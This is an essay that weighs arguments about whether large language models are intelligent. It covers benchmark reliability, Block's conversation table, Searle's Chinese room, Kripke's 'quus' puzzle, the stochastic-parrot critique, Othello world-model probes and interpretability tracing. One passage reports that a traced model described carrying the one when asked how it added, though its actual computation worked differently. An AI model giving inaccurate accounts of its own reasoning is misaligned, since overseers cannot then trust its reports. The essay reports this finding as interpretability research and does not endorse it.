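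Recent tests make this easier to judge because they repeat their questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, and 100% when they needed only one success in several tries. But when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of the same question, the average fell to 85.8%. For the weakest models, the gap between the two scores was up to 80 percentage points.

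These models have the abilities, but they don't always use them successfully. This probably happens less often in ordinary use than on the exam, because the team built the exam from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong. Still, people rarely miscount mugs on one occasion and count them correctly on the next. The models' unreliability matters to anyone who wants to hand a task over to them. It also matters to the argument from the higher tiers, because we expect an expert to do the easy things every time.

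Errors about pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped with them much less than it did with text. Two other tests from November 2026 had similar results. *TuringSpace* (2026) had models solve visual puzzles by clicking and dragging on a screen. Misreading the picture caused 57% of their failures, and reasoning errors caused about a third. Even on puzzles meant to test reasoning, which required turning or folding an object in the mind, misreading caused 35 of the 63 failures, so the models often went wrong before they could begin to reason.

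The strongest evidence of a missing ability comes from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual test with 2,876 items. Eight models tried each item three times, and 461 items were never solved. If each try had an independent one-in-five chance of success, fewer than 1% of the items would have remained unsolved after all 24 tries. Counting objects was the worst category, with 62% of its items never solved. A clumsy prompt or one company's training mistakes could hardly produce this pattern, so we can conclude that these models are bad at counting objects in images. But this is a weakness in how current systems process images, and nobody has shown that better engineering could not fix it.

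Models also state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases and often assert them just as confidently. Some readers at Daily Nous found this reply too hasty. One observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends and will tend to make her mistakes there, whereas an LLM's mistakes are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict. This suggests that those models were worse than people at recognising what they didn't know, which is itself a cognitive ability.

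Philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call a mixture of abilities like this "strange intelligence." In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they reject the idea that intelligence lies on a single line, with people at one point and machines approaching it from below. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, in combinations that we never see in people.

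If they are right, the comparison with other people is less straightforward than Chen and colleagues suggest. A few exams tell us a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together. We can assume that someone who can prove a theorem in functional analysis can also count the mugs on a table, but we can't assume this about an LLM. By the same reasoning, we can't infer from an LLM's trouble with the mugs that it doesn't understand the theorem.

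## Could a machine behave intelligently without being intelligent?

### Block's table of conversations

Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour. Their critics reply that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He was arguing against an improved version of Turing's proposal, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might type.

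Suppose a test lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and records on tape those in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies sound like one person's, the team might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up.

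The machine has a sensible answer to everything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun before the test began, as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares it with a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones's play looks brilliant until we learn that he copies each grandmaster's moves in his game with the other.

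Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called psychologism. He didn't require other minds to work like ours. If Martians could write for our journals and enjoy our films, he said, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology differed from ours. He also thought that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence rather than just its makers', as children do despite everything their parents did for them.

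He rules out only processing as simple as the table's, and admits that he can't say exactly how rich the processing has to be. In a footnote he adds that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers. The machine is therefore unintelligent because it does so little with each question, regardless of where its answers came from.

### A system too small to be a table

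Block estimated the size of his table. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The same calculation for an LLM with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, so the last column below assumes that only two continuations make sense at each point, which is far fewer than real conversation allows.

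| Length of text in tokens | All possible texts | Texts with two sensible continuations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^10 | 4 |
| 3 | 10^15 | 8 |
| 40 | 10^200 | About 10^12 |
| 100 | 10^500 | About 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 10^5000 | About 10^301 |

An LLM may have memorised many passages, but it can't be a table of conversations with a stored reply for each. A large model has roughly 10^12 parameters (weights). If each one could store a whole entry, the model could hold a reply to every possible text of two tokens, but not to every text of three. Even if only two tokens could sensibly follow each one, it would run out of room after 40 tokens, or about 30 words. People routinely give LLMs much longer prompts and get sensible answers.

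Block answered the objection that his machine is too big to build. His opponents were defining intelligence, he argued, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. Other philosophers tried to repair the definition. Daniel Dennett proposed adding that the system must produce its sensible replies without the amount of searching it has to do growing exponentially. Block pointed out that this condition is about what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. He was right, but a defender of LLMs can also accept psychologism and argue that the models have the right kind of processing.

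Tim Maudlin used the same table to object to Chen and colleagues. Replying to a reader at Daily Nous in February 2026, he called its impossible size "beside the point", because the example only has to show that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour. How large or complicated such a system must be is a separate question.

The table is a counterexample to the informal definition of general intelligence that Chen and colleagues start from, since it could do all the typed tasks without being intelligent. But their main argument is an inference to the best explanation, so the table's size matters a great deal. A monkey at a keyboard could in principle type *Hamlet*, but nobody doubts for that reason that the play had an author. Similarly, the mere possibility of a table larger than the universe is no reason to think that a machine in a data centre works like one.

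Maudlin also cites LLMs as proof that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be smaller than the visible universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen's team disagree about. His other reason for doubt is that engineers built the models. He would find the same behaviour more convincing in a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. But if Block is right about the cosmic accident, a system's history matters only as evidence of how it works, and better evidence about its processing could outweigh it.

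A system far too small to store every answer in a table must work out its answers using procedures that each work for a great many conversations, but that alone doesn't make it intelligent. A table of every sum of two numbers of up to eight digits would have 10^16 entries, and a pocket calculator replaces it with a small circuit that adds the digits column by column. ELIZA is also tiny, and it can respond to any sentence. The size of LLMs rules out pure storage as an explanation of what they do, but they could still be a patchwork of memorised fragments and shallow rules.

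Such a patchwork becomes a worse explanation as the tasks get more varied and less like the training data, and proving an open problem is about as unfamiliar as a task can be. Researchers can also look for the procedures directly, and a commenter on Leiter Reports argues that the circuits they have found inside models don't fit the idea that LLMs merely interpolate between training examples. Block suggested that the missing richness might have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and nothing in his argument implies that an LLM couldn't do that.

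### Searle's Chinese room

Unlike Block's argument, Searle's applies to every program, however sophisticated. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out of the restaurant without paying, a program of this type could answer that he hadn't eaten it, even though the story didn't say so.

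Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third with more rules that tell him which symbols to send back. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a "script" (background information about restaurants, for instance), the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he sends back "answers" and the English rules a "program".

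They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about these in the ordinary way. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. To a reader outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

As far as the Chinese is concerned, Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. If running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, he argues, it can't make a computer understand Chinese either. He could be following any program, so the argument covers LLMs as well. For an LLM, the rulebook would contain the model's weights, and he would do the multiplications with pencil and paper.

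Searle later put the argument into premises, which a set of teaching notes, SIUE's *Searle*, lays out as follows:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols according to their form.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics. Our thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

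Almost everyone accepts the second premise, and most of the dispute is about the third. According to the notes, the third premise is a logical truth, because one formal system can have infinitely many interpretations. A short string of symbols certainly can, but a long text leaves much less freedom. For example, a simple substitution cipher in English usually has only one readable solution once it is a few dozen letters long. But solving it means translating it into a language the codebreaker already understands, and Searle would ask how the symbols of that language got their meaning.

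### The replies and Searle's answers

Searle had tried the example on AI researchers and collected their replies. Supporters of the **systems reply** accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands. They therefore deny that the man's lack of understanding shows that the machine lacks it too. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, and Searle says he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

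Some supporters respond that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are completely different, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He also objects that if taking in information and giving out results were enough for understanding, we would have to say that his stomach understands things.

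Searle's answer about memorising the rules assumes that if anything inside him understood Chinese, he would understand it too. Computers give us a reason to doubt this, because one computer can simulate another that runs programs the first can't run directly, even though the simulated computer exists only as part of what the first is doing. The scale of the example may also mislead us. If the man did the arithmetic for a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token, at one operation per second, he would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token. It is hard to know what to expect of such a process by picturing someone shuffling cards. The critics have shown that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether something else in the room understands Chinese, but Searle is right that they need a reason to think it does and can't just assert it.

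The **robot reply** is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and with arms and legs that it controls. Its supporters grant that shuffling symbols is not enough for understanding, but say that the robot's symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle welcomes the concession, since strong AI was supposed to be about programs alone. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still just matching shapes. Supporters of the systems reply can respond that his ignorance doesn't prove that the robot understands nothing, if it didn't prove that about the room.

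In the **brain simulator reply**, the program imitates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Supporters of the reply argue that if this machine understands nothing, we can't say that the speaker does either. They reject the third premise outright because they think the right formal organisation is sufficient for understanding. Searle replaces the computer with a system of water pipes in which every connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. The pipes copy the pattern of the firings, but in his view they lack the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding.

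A functionalist says that a system with exactly the speaker's organisation understands, however odd it looks, and Searle says that it doesn't. The thought experiment does little to settle this disagreement. For that, we would need an independent account of the causal powers that Searle thinks understanding requires, and of why pipes or chips couldn't have them.

Searle also considered the objection that Chen and colleagues would make, that our only evidence that other people understand anything is their behaviour. He replied that his question was what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He argued that we must be attributing more than a program and its output, because these can exist without understanding. This reply depends on the Chinese room argument succeeding, so it can't persuade anyone who already doubts that argument. Searle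 did agree that we would naturally attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person if we knew nothing about how it worked, but he thought we would change our minds once we learned that it was following a formal program.

### Understanding, consciousness or intelligence?

Searle's paper is about understanding, and more generally about intentionality, the feature of mental states that makes them about something, rather than about performance. He stipulates that the man's answers are perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect a computer to fail at any task, and a machine with no understanding in his sense could still score very high on Legg and Hutter's measure. The argument also doesn't imply a limit on how efficiently a machine could learn, because the rulebook could include rules for changing the rules after each conversation.

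Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that we are machines ourselves, that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that other chemistry might work as well. In his view, even a digital computer might think, but not just because it was running the right program.

The argument's link with consciousness is less obvious. We are sure that the man doesn't understand Chinese because we imagine being him and finding the symbols meaningless. This is a good test of whether he consciously understands, but a poor test of whether the system has functional understanding. If we mean functional understanding, Searle has granted the Chinese-speaking system all the behaviour that would be evidence for it, and we have to look at the rules to see how the system produces that behaviour. If we mean conscious understanding, the argument is more persuasive, but its conclusion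 is about consciousness and leaves open whether a program could be intelligent.

Searle's best-known comparison has the same weakness. He argues that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, so nobody should think that a simulation of understanding actually understands. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates a person doing long division finds the quotient, and a computer-generated proof is as much a proof as one written by hand. The comparison helps only if we already know whether understanding is more like rain or more like division.

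Block's table is often mentioned together with Searle's room, but Block does not accept Searle's general conclusion. He holds that some systems would be intelligent even if little people inside them did all the symbol manipulation. He thinks others are unintelligent because the causal relations among their internal states don't mirror those among ours. Block's view therefore requires us to examine each program, whereas Searle thinks no program could be enough.

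### Feser and determinate concepts

The philosopher Edward Feser replied to Chen and colleagues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He says their arguments repeatedly assume what they are meant to prove, and he wants to separate the question of what it would be for AI to be intelligent from the question of how we could tell that it was. He also has an older argument that a computer could not have an intellect. Following Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, he holds that intellect, strictly speaking, is the ability to grasp abstract concepts, which differs from having mental images, which he regards as physical. He argues that concepts are determinate, meaning that there is a fact about exactly which concept someone is using, and that nothing physical is determinate in this way.

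The argument comes from the philosopher James Ross, who borrowed an example from Saul Kripke. Feser (2012), in *kripke contra computationalism*, explains it like this. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

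If so, the answer that fits your past usage is 5. All the sums you have done agree with both functions, so they can't show which one you meant. Recalling that you said to yourself "I mean plus" doesn't help, because the sceptic will ask what you meant by "plus". If you have added larger numbers, the sceptic can replace 57 with a number larger than any you have dealt with.

Kripke applied the puzzle to machines. Whatever a computer has done so far, it might be adding or quadding. If it next prints 5 for 68 + 57, that is a malfunction only if the machine was supposed to be adding. We can't work out what it was supposed to do from its physical parts, because even a melted component is working perfectly relative to some strange program. We could ask the programmer, but then the answer comes from the programmer's mind and not from the machine.

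Ross held that human thought such as squaring a number is determinate, unlike any physical process. In his view, someone who squares a number really is squaring it, not doing something that has merely matched squaring so far. He concluded that this kind of thought is not a physical process, and that a computer, which is entirely physical, never squares or adds in the sense that we do.

Several of Feser's readers objected that an engineer could inspect the machine's circuits. The circuits determine what it will do with numbers nobody has entered yet, so we aren't limited to its past outputs. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the puzzle, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the function a circuit computes also depends on how we read its voltages. In one example from the same discussion, a circuit's output voltage is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high. If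 high voltage stands for 1, the circuit computes "or". If low voltage stands for 1, the same circuit computes "and", since its output is then 1 only when both inputs are.

The other example is that real computers can only handle numbers up to a certain size. An eight-bit register holds numbers up to 255 and then starts again at 0, so if we add 200 and 100 in it, we get 44. Taken literally, the machine isn't adding, and we say that it is because we ignore the limit. But people have a limit too, since nobody could add two numbers that take longer than a lifetime to read, and we still say that people add.

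The most important objection is that the argument applies to brains too. Feser (2013), in *can machines beg question*, discusses Robert Oerter's version, which imagines a woman called Hilda who can add. If physical facts never settle which function a system computes, then the facts about Hilda's neurons don't settle it either. Oerter accuses Ross of inconsistency for applying the argument to the machine but not to her.

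Feser agrees about the neurons. He writes that nothing in the brain, considered as a computer, determines which program it is running. Natural selection can't determine it either, he argues, because for any program there is another with equal survival value. He avoids the inconsistency by holding that Hilda's intellect is not physical. He also considers whether nature contains built-in purposes, which could make it a fact that a brain is supposed to add. As an Aristotelian he takes this idea seriously, but he notes that to accept it a materialist would have to give up the modern conception of matter.

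So a materialist can't use this argument against LLMs alone. If some combination of structure, history and use is enough to make it true that Hilda's brain adds, we need a reason why a similar combination couldn't make it true that a machine adds. If nothing physical is ever enough, then people can think determinate thoughts only because something in them is not physical, and the case against machine intelligence depends on that much larger claim. One reader thought Feser's starting point was too strong. The reader suggested that, by the same reasoning, we couldn't tell from anything about a cow's body whether it was healthy or sick, which is obviously false.

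If the argument succeeded, it would apply to anything purely physical, including a computer grown from living neurons, but it would not limit what any of these systems could do. The puzzle depends on adding and quadding being able to produce the same answers for as long as we check. A machine without an intellect in Feser's sense could therefore still produce every correct sum and valid proof we ask it for.

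### What Turing's defenders concede

Rapaport defends Turing but concedes a good deal to the critics. In January 2026 he wrote that LLMs lacked many features of intelligence, such as a concern for truth, a proper way to revise their beliefs, and the ability to plan and act on their own initiative. He presented these gaps as research goals, not limits, and added that some might already be out of date. His claim that there was no evidence of planning now looks outdated, given the length of the software tasks that models complete, though they still usually act only when someone gives them a task.

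Rapaport also concedes that a Turing test measures the judge's reaction, not something inside the machine. He compares it to a televised cooking competition, where a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that other judges would love. A "credulous" judge in a friendly chat will pass systems that an "incredulous" expert would expose by aggressive questioning. He thinks LLMs have convinced the general public but not, on the whole, the experts, and he urges everyone to judge more like the experts.

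But Rapaport insists that how a system passes the Turing test is irrelevant to the judge, who sees only the output. He replies to the objection that an LLM is only predicting the next word by saying that he is only firing neurons, which is true, but that he is also writing an essay. He also maintains that cognition may turn out to be computable, because nobody has produced a generally accepted argument that any essential part of it is not.

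None of this settles whether Block's table thinks, and Rapaport doesn't believe Turing was trying to answer such questions. He thinks the test was always about how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent. He quotes Turing's 1948 remark that one person may consider a system intelligent and another may not, because the second has found out the rules of its behaviour. Anyone who admires Jones's chess and then learns how he chooses his moves goes from the first view to the second. This has not happened yet with LLMs, because engineers know how they trained the models but can't yet read most of the resulting procedures from the weights.

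## Does training to predict the next word leave a model with only surface patterns?

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known argument against LLMs implies that we can know what kind of thing a model is from how it was trained, without examining its weights. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning that chance plays a part.

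"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language pairs forms, such as sounds or written marks, with meanings, and that the training data contains only the forms. People who talk to each other share background knowledge, want to convey something, and keep track of what the other person has in mind. We use the same skills when we read a stranger's text, and build up a partial picture of its author. We do this by reflex even when a machine produced the text, so we supply part of the coherence we find in it.

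Bender has not changed her mind. In a February interview, El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she said that language models only manipulate form. In November, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she still denied that there was any mind behind the text. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, add that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. Her view is about how the models produce their output, so new results in mathematics don't count against it.

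The parrot argument usually combines two claims, that language models only recombine word statistics and that nothing that only does this can think. For the argument to work, both claims must be true under the same meaning of "word statistics", and it is hard to find a meaning that makes them both true.

In the narrow sense, word statistics are facts about which words tend to occur close together. Older programs called n-gram models used these statistics to predict each word from the last few, usually five or fewer. Such a program plausibly can't think, but a transformer draws on far more of the text, as Bender, Gebru and colleagues themselves point out. In the broad sense, any regularity in text is a word statistic, including the probability that "95" follows "36 + 59 =" or that a valid step follows an unfinished proof. LLMs certainly use statistics in this sense, but a system that gets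 them right for sums and proofs that nobody has written down must be doing something a lot like adding and proving. Calling these probabilities word statistics doesn't explain how the model computes them.

### Explaining behaviour by its history

Many arguments against machine minds have the same form as this one. When an LLM gives sensible advice or solves a puzzle, which would be evidence of thought in a person, a critic replies that the model's history or mechanism explains the behaviour instead. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call this the etiological strategy, from the Greek for "cause".

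Sometimes the critic means that we don't need thought to explain what a model does. If "it was trained to predict the next token" explains why a model completed a syllogism, we don't need to add that it reasoned. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this works only if the two explanations compete and the critic's is better. Often they don't compete, just as Rapaport can be firing neurons and writing an essay at the same time. "Predicting the next token" also covers many different tasks. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small logic task, and nothing about the training goal prevents a model from learning to do it by reasoning.

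When the explanations do compete, simplicity is a reason to prefer one only if they are otherwise equally good. Critics usually prefer theirs because it is simpler, but "it predicts the next token" could explain any output after the fact. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. A model that passes by working out what other people believe should also pass quite different tests of that ability, while one that passes by matching the story to similar ones should fail when the details change. Both hypotheses can therefore be tested, and both are compatible with the model having learned to predict tokens.

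Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the strategy succeeds against reports of experience. The training data is full of people describing their feelings, which is enough to explain why a model might write that it feels sad. Someone who isn't sad can still copy a description of sadness. I think arithmetic differs in a way that matters for the rest of the evidence, because nobody can copy the answer to a sum that has never been written down.

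Other critics think a model's training rules out thought altogether. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that an LLM's text can't be based on a representation of the world or of what the reader is thinking, because the LLM never exchanged thoughts with anyone during training. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent what people believe and want because this helps it predict what they write. It might also learn this from later training on human preferences. This reply shows only that the critics haven't proved their case. To find out whether a network has such representations, we have to look inside it.

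### The comparison with evolution

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that critics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. It compares training to evolution, which selected our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing. People still solve equations without thinking about having children, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy.

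The post acknowledges that the comparison is slightly off. Evolution is more like the companies that design the models, and next-token prediction is more like the way a brain learns during a lifetime. The theory of predictive coding holds that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child would then learn to add partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Predictive coding is influential but still disputed as a general account of the brain, so the argument is safer when it relies on evolution alone.

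Another difference between evolution and training favours the critics. A genome is far too small to store what a person needs to know, so evolution had to produce brains that learn. Training adjusts a model's billions of weights directly, and these have room for a great many passages, so a model can lower its prediction error by memorising. The comparison with evolution shows that a model trained only to predict need not be limited to predicting, but it does not show that training produced anything better than memorised fragments.

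### An Othello board inside a network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model learns more than surface patterns in a case simple enough to check. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move, and the tokens did not indicate which squares were neighbours.

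After training, the model's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes, small separate classifiers that use the network's internal activity to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of the squares. Since a powerful enough probe might compute the board itself, they also ran probes on an untrained network, where the error was about 26%. The difference had to come from what the trained network had learned.

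A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the most important experiment tested cause. Let x be the network's activity at some layer and B′ a board that differs from the real one in a single square. The researchers repeatedly applied the update

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. This nudges the activity until the probe reads the altered board. They let the network continue from there and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on B′. Without the change, it made an average of 2.68 errors per case, counting both missing and illegal moves. With the change, it made 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could ever reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No memorised game could have supplied those answers.

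Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's activity, did badly at first. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found that these probes work well when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

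The Othello result refutes the general claim that training on sequences can never leave a model with more than surface patterns. It doesn't show how much of the world an LLM represents, because Othello is far simpler than the world and a list of moves determines the position exactly, whereas ordinary text describes the world incompletely and often wrongly.

### Tracing a computation in a language model

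In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced some of the computations in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and published the results as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Individual neurons in an LLM are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network that imitates parts of the model using more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features led to a given answer, then tested the explanation by changing those features in the original model.

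In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", consistent with a memorised link between the two. They also found a path on which "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step helped to cause the answer.

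To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. Features for adding final digits were also active elsewhere, such as in tables where the next number depended on a sum, and changing them changed the answer as expected. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as a school textbook would. Its explanation seems to imitate human text, though its arithmetic did not.

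The third case was a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, whereas a system that considered only the next word might be expected to look for a rhyme when it reached the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they activated features for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word. The model still produced one token at a time, but it chose the earlier words to suit a later one.

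A later Anthropic study, which Astral Codex Ten described in February 2026, examined how Claude decides where to break a line in text of a fixed width. A line break is a token, so to predict it correctly the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents the count as a position on a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the width of the line by, in effect, rotating one curve against another. A separate dimension for every possible count would take too much of the network's capacity, and a single dimension would be too imprecise. Training to predict the next token thus produced a procedure for measuring and comparing lengths.

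These examples were selected, so we can't conclude that most of an LLM's answers come from such orderly procedures. The 2025 team reported that its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out much of what the model was doing. But a stochastic parrot was not supposed to plan ahead or combine facts through an intermediate step, and the researchers confirmed, by intervening on the causes, that the model did both.

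### Good predictions from a bad map

Other researchers have found networks that predict very well without a coherent representation of what they are predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and could find good routes between new pairs of points.

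A network with an accurate map should treat two routes to the same crossing as equivalent, because the same onward journeys are possible after both. It should also distinguish between routes to different crossings if an onward journey is possible from one crossing but not the other. The taxi networks often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over others at impossible angles. These faults mattered when conditions changed. In one test, closing about 1% of the streets reduced the share of successful journeys from nearly all to about two-thirds.

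Vafa's team then turned to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their future positions accurately. Newton explained such orbits by a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When the team trained the transformer further to predict the forces, the formula that best fit its predictions was nothing like Newton's, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

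Accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law. Johannes Kepler was intelligent, and he described the planets' orbits very well decades before anyone could explain them by gravity. But his laws were the same for every planet, while the network seems to have relied on rules that worked for particular cases.

These results fit the Othello experiments better than they first appear to. Vafa and colleagues applied their map tests to Othello too, and the network trained on random games did well while one trained on championship games did badly. Random play leads to many different positions, so a network that hasn't learned the rules will soon make mistakes. Experts play a much narrower range of games, where rougher methods are usually good enough. A network apparently learns as much of the structure as it needs to predict its training data, which may be a full model, a patchwork, or something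 in between. Varied data should therefore help, but a high score alone doesn't show which of these a network has learned.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The parrot argument was about models that learned from existing text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, so models no longer learn only from what people have written. Bender points out in El Español that companies have paid people to write sample dialogues and answers. Learning from those samples is still imitation, but her point doesn't cover training in which the only feedback is whether the answer was right.

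In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much this can add by training a base model on problems with checkable answers, without first giving it examples of human reasoning. The model's success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out ones the base model already had. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training and let each try every problem many times. The trained models did better on a single try, but with enough tries the base models solved as many problems or more. The training seemed to have made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

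If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2% and k = 256, this is more than 99%. A base model that nearly always fails can therefore appear able to solve the problem. It may also reach a correct final answer by luck after bad reasoning, although Yue's team checked some of the solutions and found that this did not explain their results.

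A team at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that the training had been too short. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, their model solved some problems that the base model failed on every try. The distinction between creating an ability and bringing it out is also less useful for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 tries. If training raises the rate to 99.9% per step, it will succeed about nine times in ten. The base model could already produce each step, but a beginner who knows the rules of chess can also make each move of a brilliant game, and we still say she has learned something when she starts to choose the right moves.

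### Impossible languages

In "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a 2023 New York Times essay, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued that LLMs can learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease. Chomsky holds that children hear too little speech to work out a grammar from it alone, and that they succeed because an inborn language faculty limits which grammars they consider. Human grammars depend on how words group into phrases, and no known language forms the negative by, for example, putting "not" after the fourth word of a sentence. A model that learned such a rule as easily as a real one would not be learning language as people do.

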